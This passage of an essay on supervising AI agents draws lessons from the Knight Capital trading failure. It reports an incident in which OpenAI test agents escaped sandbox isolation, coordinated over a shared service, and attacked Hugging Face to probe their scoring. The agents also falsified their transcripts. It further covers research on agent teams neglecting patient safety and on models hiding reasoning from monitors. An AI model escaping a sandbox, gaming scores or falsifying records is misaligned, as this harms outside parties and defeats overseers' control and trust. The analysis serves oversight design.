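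The second accident happened at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and an old, faulty program started running there. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, found that Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million.

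Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within a second. If the limit had stopped the orders there and losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

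Knight relied on people to notice problems instead. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. A human on the loop who saw delayed data and no limits was almost no protection against software making about 1,500 trades a second.

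Knight also violated the SEC's 2010 market-access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders exceeding preset financial limits. Chief executives must certify the controls every year. The SEC (2013) said that Knight, in its own review, had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, rather than considering how the router might malfunction. The SEC fined the firm $12 million.

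A spending cap on an AI agent must likewise control spending directly. A prepaid account with $500 stops an agent from spending more even if nobody is watching, whereas an email about a $500 budget may go unread. The cap must also apply to the whole team of agents, as the market-access rule does to a whole firm, because 1,200 agents with $500 each could spend $600,000 without any agent exceeding its limit.

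### Twelve hundred agents that should have been alone

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access, and the operating system usually confines it to the user's current workspace. This limit works without the agent's cooperation, as did the separate gate on the simulated drone.

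In July 2026 OpenAI was testing in sandboxes how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate through a shared internal service for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI's test calculated their scores.

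OpenAI's boundary was much less physical than an interceptor's. An interceptor's fuel limits its range regardless of its software, but a sandbox is itself software, and agents usually need some openings in it to do useful work. Each opening may also connect to systems that other agents use. Isolating the agents required separating them from each other as well as from the internet, but the shared service didn't keep its users' activity separate.

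OpenAI had an earlier chance to discover this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. They had the shared service rebuilt and revoked the agents' credentials, the digital keys that give access to accounts. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

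Revoking a credential works well to stop an agent when the credential is its only means of access. Here the agents found other routes, as well as Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet and that OpenAI couldn't revoke. Credentials that expire after a few minutes, like a drone's expiring permission to attack, would limit the damage even if nobody noticed a theft, but only if every system the agent might reach uses them.

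An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, eight days after the main attack on Hugging Face began and more than seven weeks after the first observations in May. The time to notice was again the largest term in the bound on how much a system can do before it is stopped. The agents sent about one message every six seconds on average, so a person who spent ten seconds reading each one would have kept falling further behind.

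A limit on effort might have prevented much of this with little lost. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones mainly responsible had used very large amounts of computing. Stopping them sooner, or giving them an acceptable way to report that a task seemed impossible, would have removed part of the motive, though it wouldn't have closed the hole in the sandbox.

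### Reading the logs

OpenAI's agents left far better records than most attack drones do. METR's team had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But three people with six days at OpenAI's offices couldn't read it all. Reading the messages alone, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 194 hours, and the transcripts were extremely long. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

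Random sampling can detect widespread misbehavior with much less reading, but it is a poor way to catch misbehavior as it starts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, reviewers who carefully read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 1,200 agents that used the board. A few hours after the board's first message, when only about 50 agents had joined, the chance would have been about 15%. Reviewers could improve the odds by reading more transcripts from tasks that no model had solved.

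The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, although the falsifications it saw were all small. Linked fingerprints wouldn't have revealed entries that were false from the start, so reviewers would have to compare the transcript with a record the agent couldn't alter, such as the shared service's own log.

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, 38 days after the alert. The investigation of the Minab strike was far slower, although much of its evidence was in a country at war with the investigators. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR acknowledges that it considered its relationship with AI companies while drafting, but says it stands by its conclusions. It did not check OpenAI's account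 of the earlier warnings, so the dates from May and June depend on OpenAI's own report.

### Responsibility in a team of agents

The agents in OpenAI's tests organized themselves without permission. But a team can also behave worse than one agent when its members do what their developers expect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one agent or a team of nine had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for part of the program.

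The task called for software that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so treating those 27 and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice.

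Teams of agents sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the software that teams built had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the software a single agent built. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A single agent's test results therefore predict poorly how a team of the same agents will behave, and choosing a more capable model doesn't reliably help.

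Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members often completed their own part without testing the whole program. When they found harm, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Statistically, whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. This explanation was much weaker on the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

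Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one named agent who had authority to change any part of the program. The comparison is also useful for armed swarms because it distinguishes checking whether each member did its task from checking whether the group should be doing what it does.

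These results come only from Claude models working on artificial tasks whose goals could not all be met at once. Higher safety scores also came with higher costs, so someone who cared most about the budget might have preferred the teams' software. An AI agent serving as safety lead can't answer to an investigator or a court, so a person still has to choose the lead, define its authority and take responsibility for the arrangement.

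### Where agents differ from weapons

The biggest advantage of supervising software agents is that many of their actions can wait. A software company can hold an outgoing payment for ten minutes by changing a setting, while a missile defender needs a better radar to gain another minute. The company can also save a copy of a file before an agent edits it, so a bad edit can be undone, unlike a missile strike.

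In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example, 80 would be irreversible. The table compares how long one person would need to judge different groups of actions at ten seconds per action.

| Actions that need a person's approval | Number | Time needed |
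|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 | About 28 hours |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 2 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 13 minutes |
| Cases the automated reviewer left to the user | 3 | 30 seconds |

Per-action approval is therefore feasible for agents if people reserve it for actions that are hard to undo, such as revealing a password to an outsider, and not for ones like deleting a file that has a backup. They could also spend a minute on each of the 80 instead of ten seconds, which would take 80 minutes. But somebody has to identify those 80 correctly. Anthropic's estimate comes from its own AI model's judgment of single actions, and a step that looks harmless can have a permanent effect later.

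People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer a different design, rather than because they spotted a danger. Still, the rejections show that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, and a plan lays out the sequence of actions, which is hard to see in separate requests.

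The greatest disadvantage is that an agent may reason about the people and software overseeing it. At the base, the enemy may study the limits and try to deceive the radar, but the defenders' own interceptors don't. OpenAI's agents guessed how their transcripts would affect their scores and tried to change the transcripts accordingly. They guessed wrong and gained nothing from the attempt. A correct guess would have made the problem harder to find, because the scores would have indicated success.

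*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This weakens a source of evidence that METR relied on heavily. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their automated reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

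The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even though nobody had disguised them. A fair test of an approval system should therefore also include commands that an agent has disguised as routine, and check the result against records the agent can't change.
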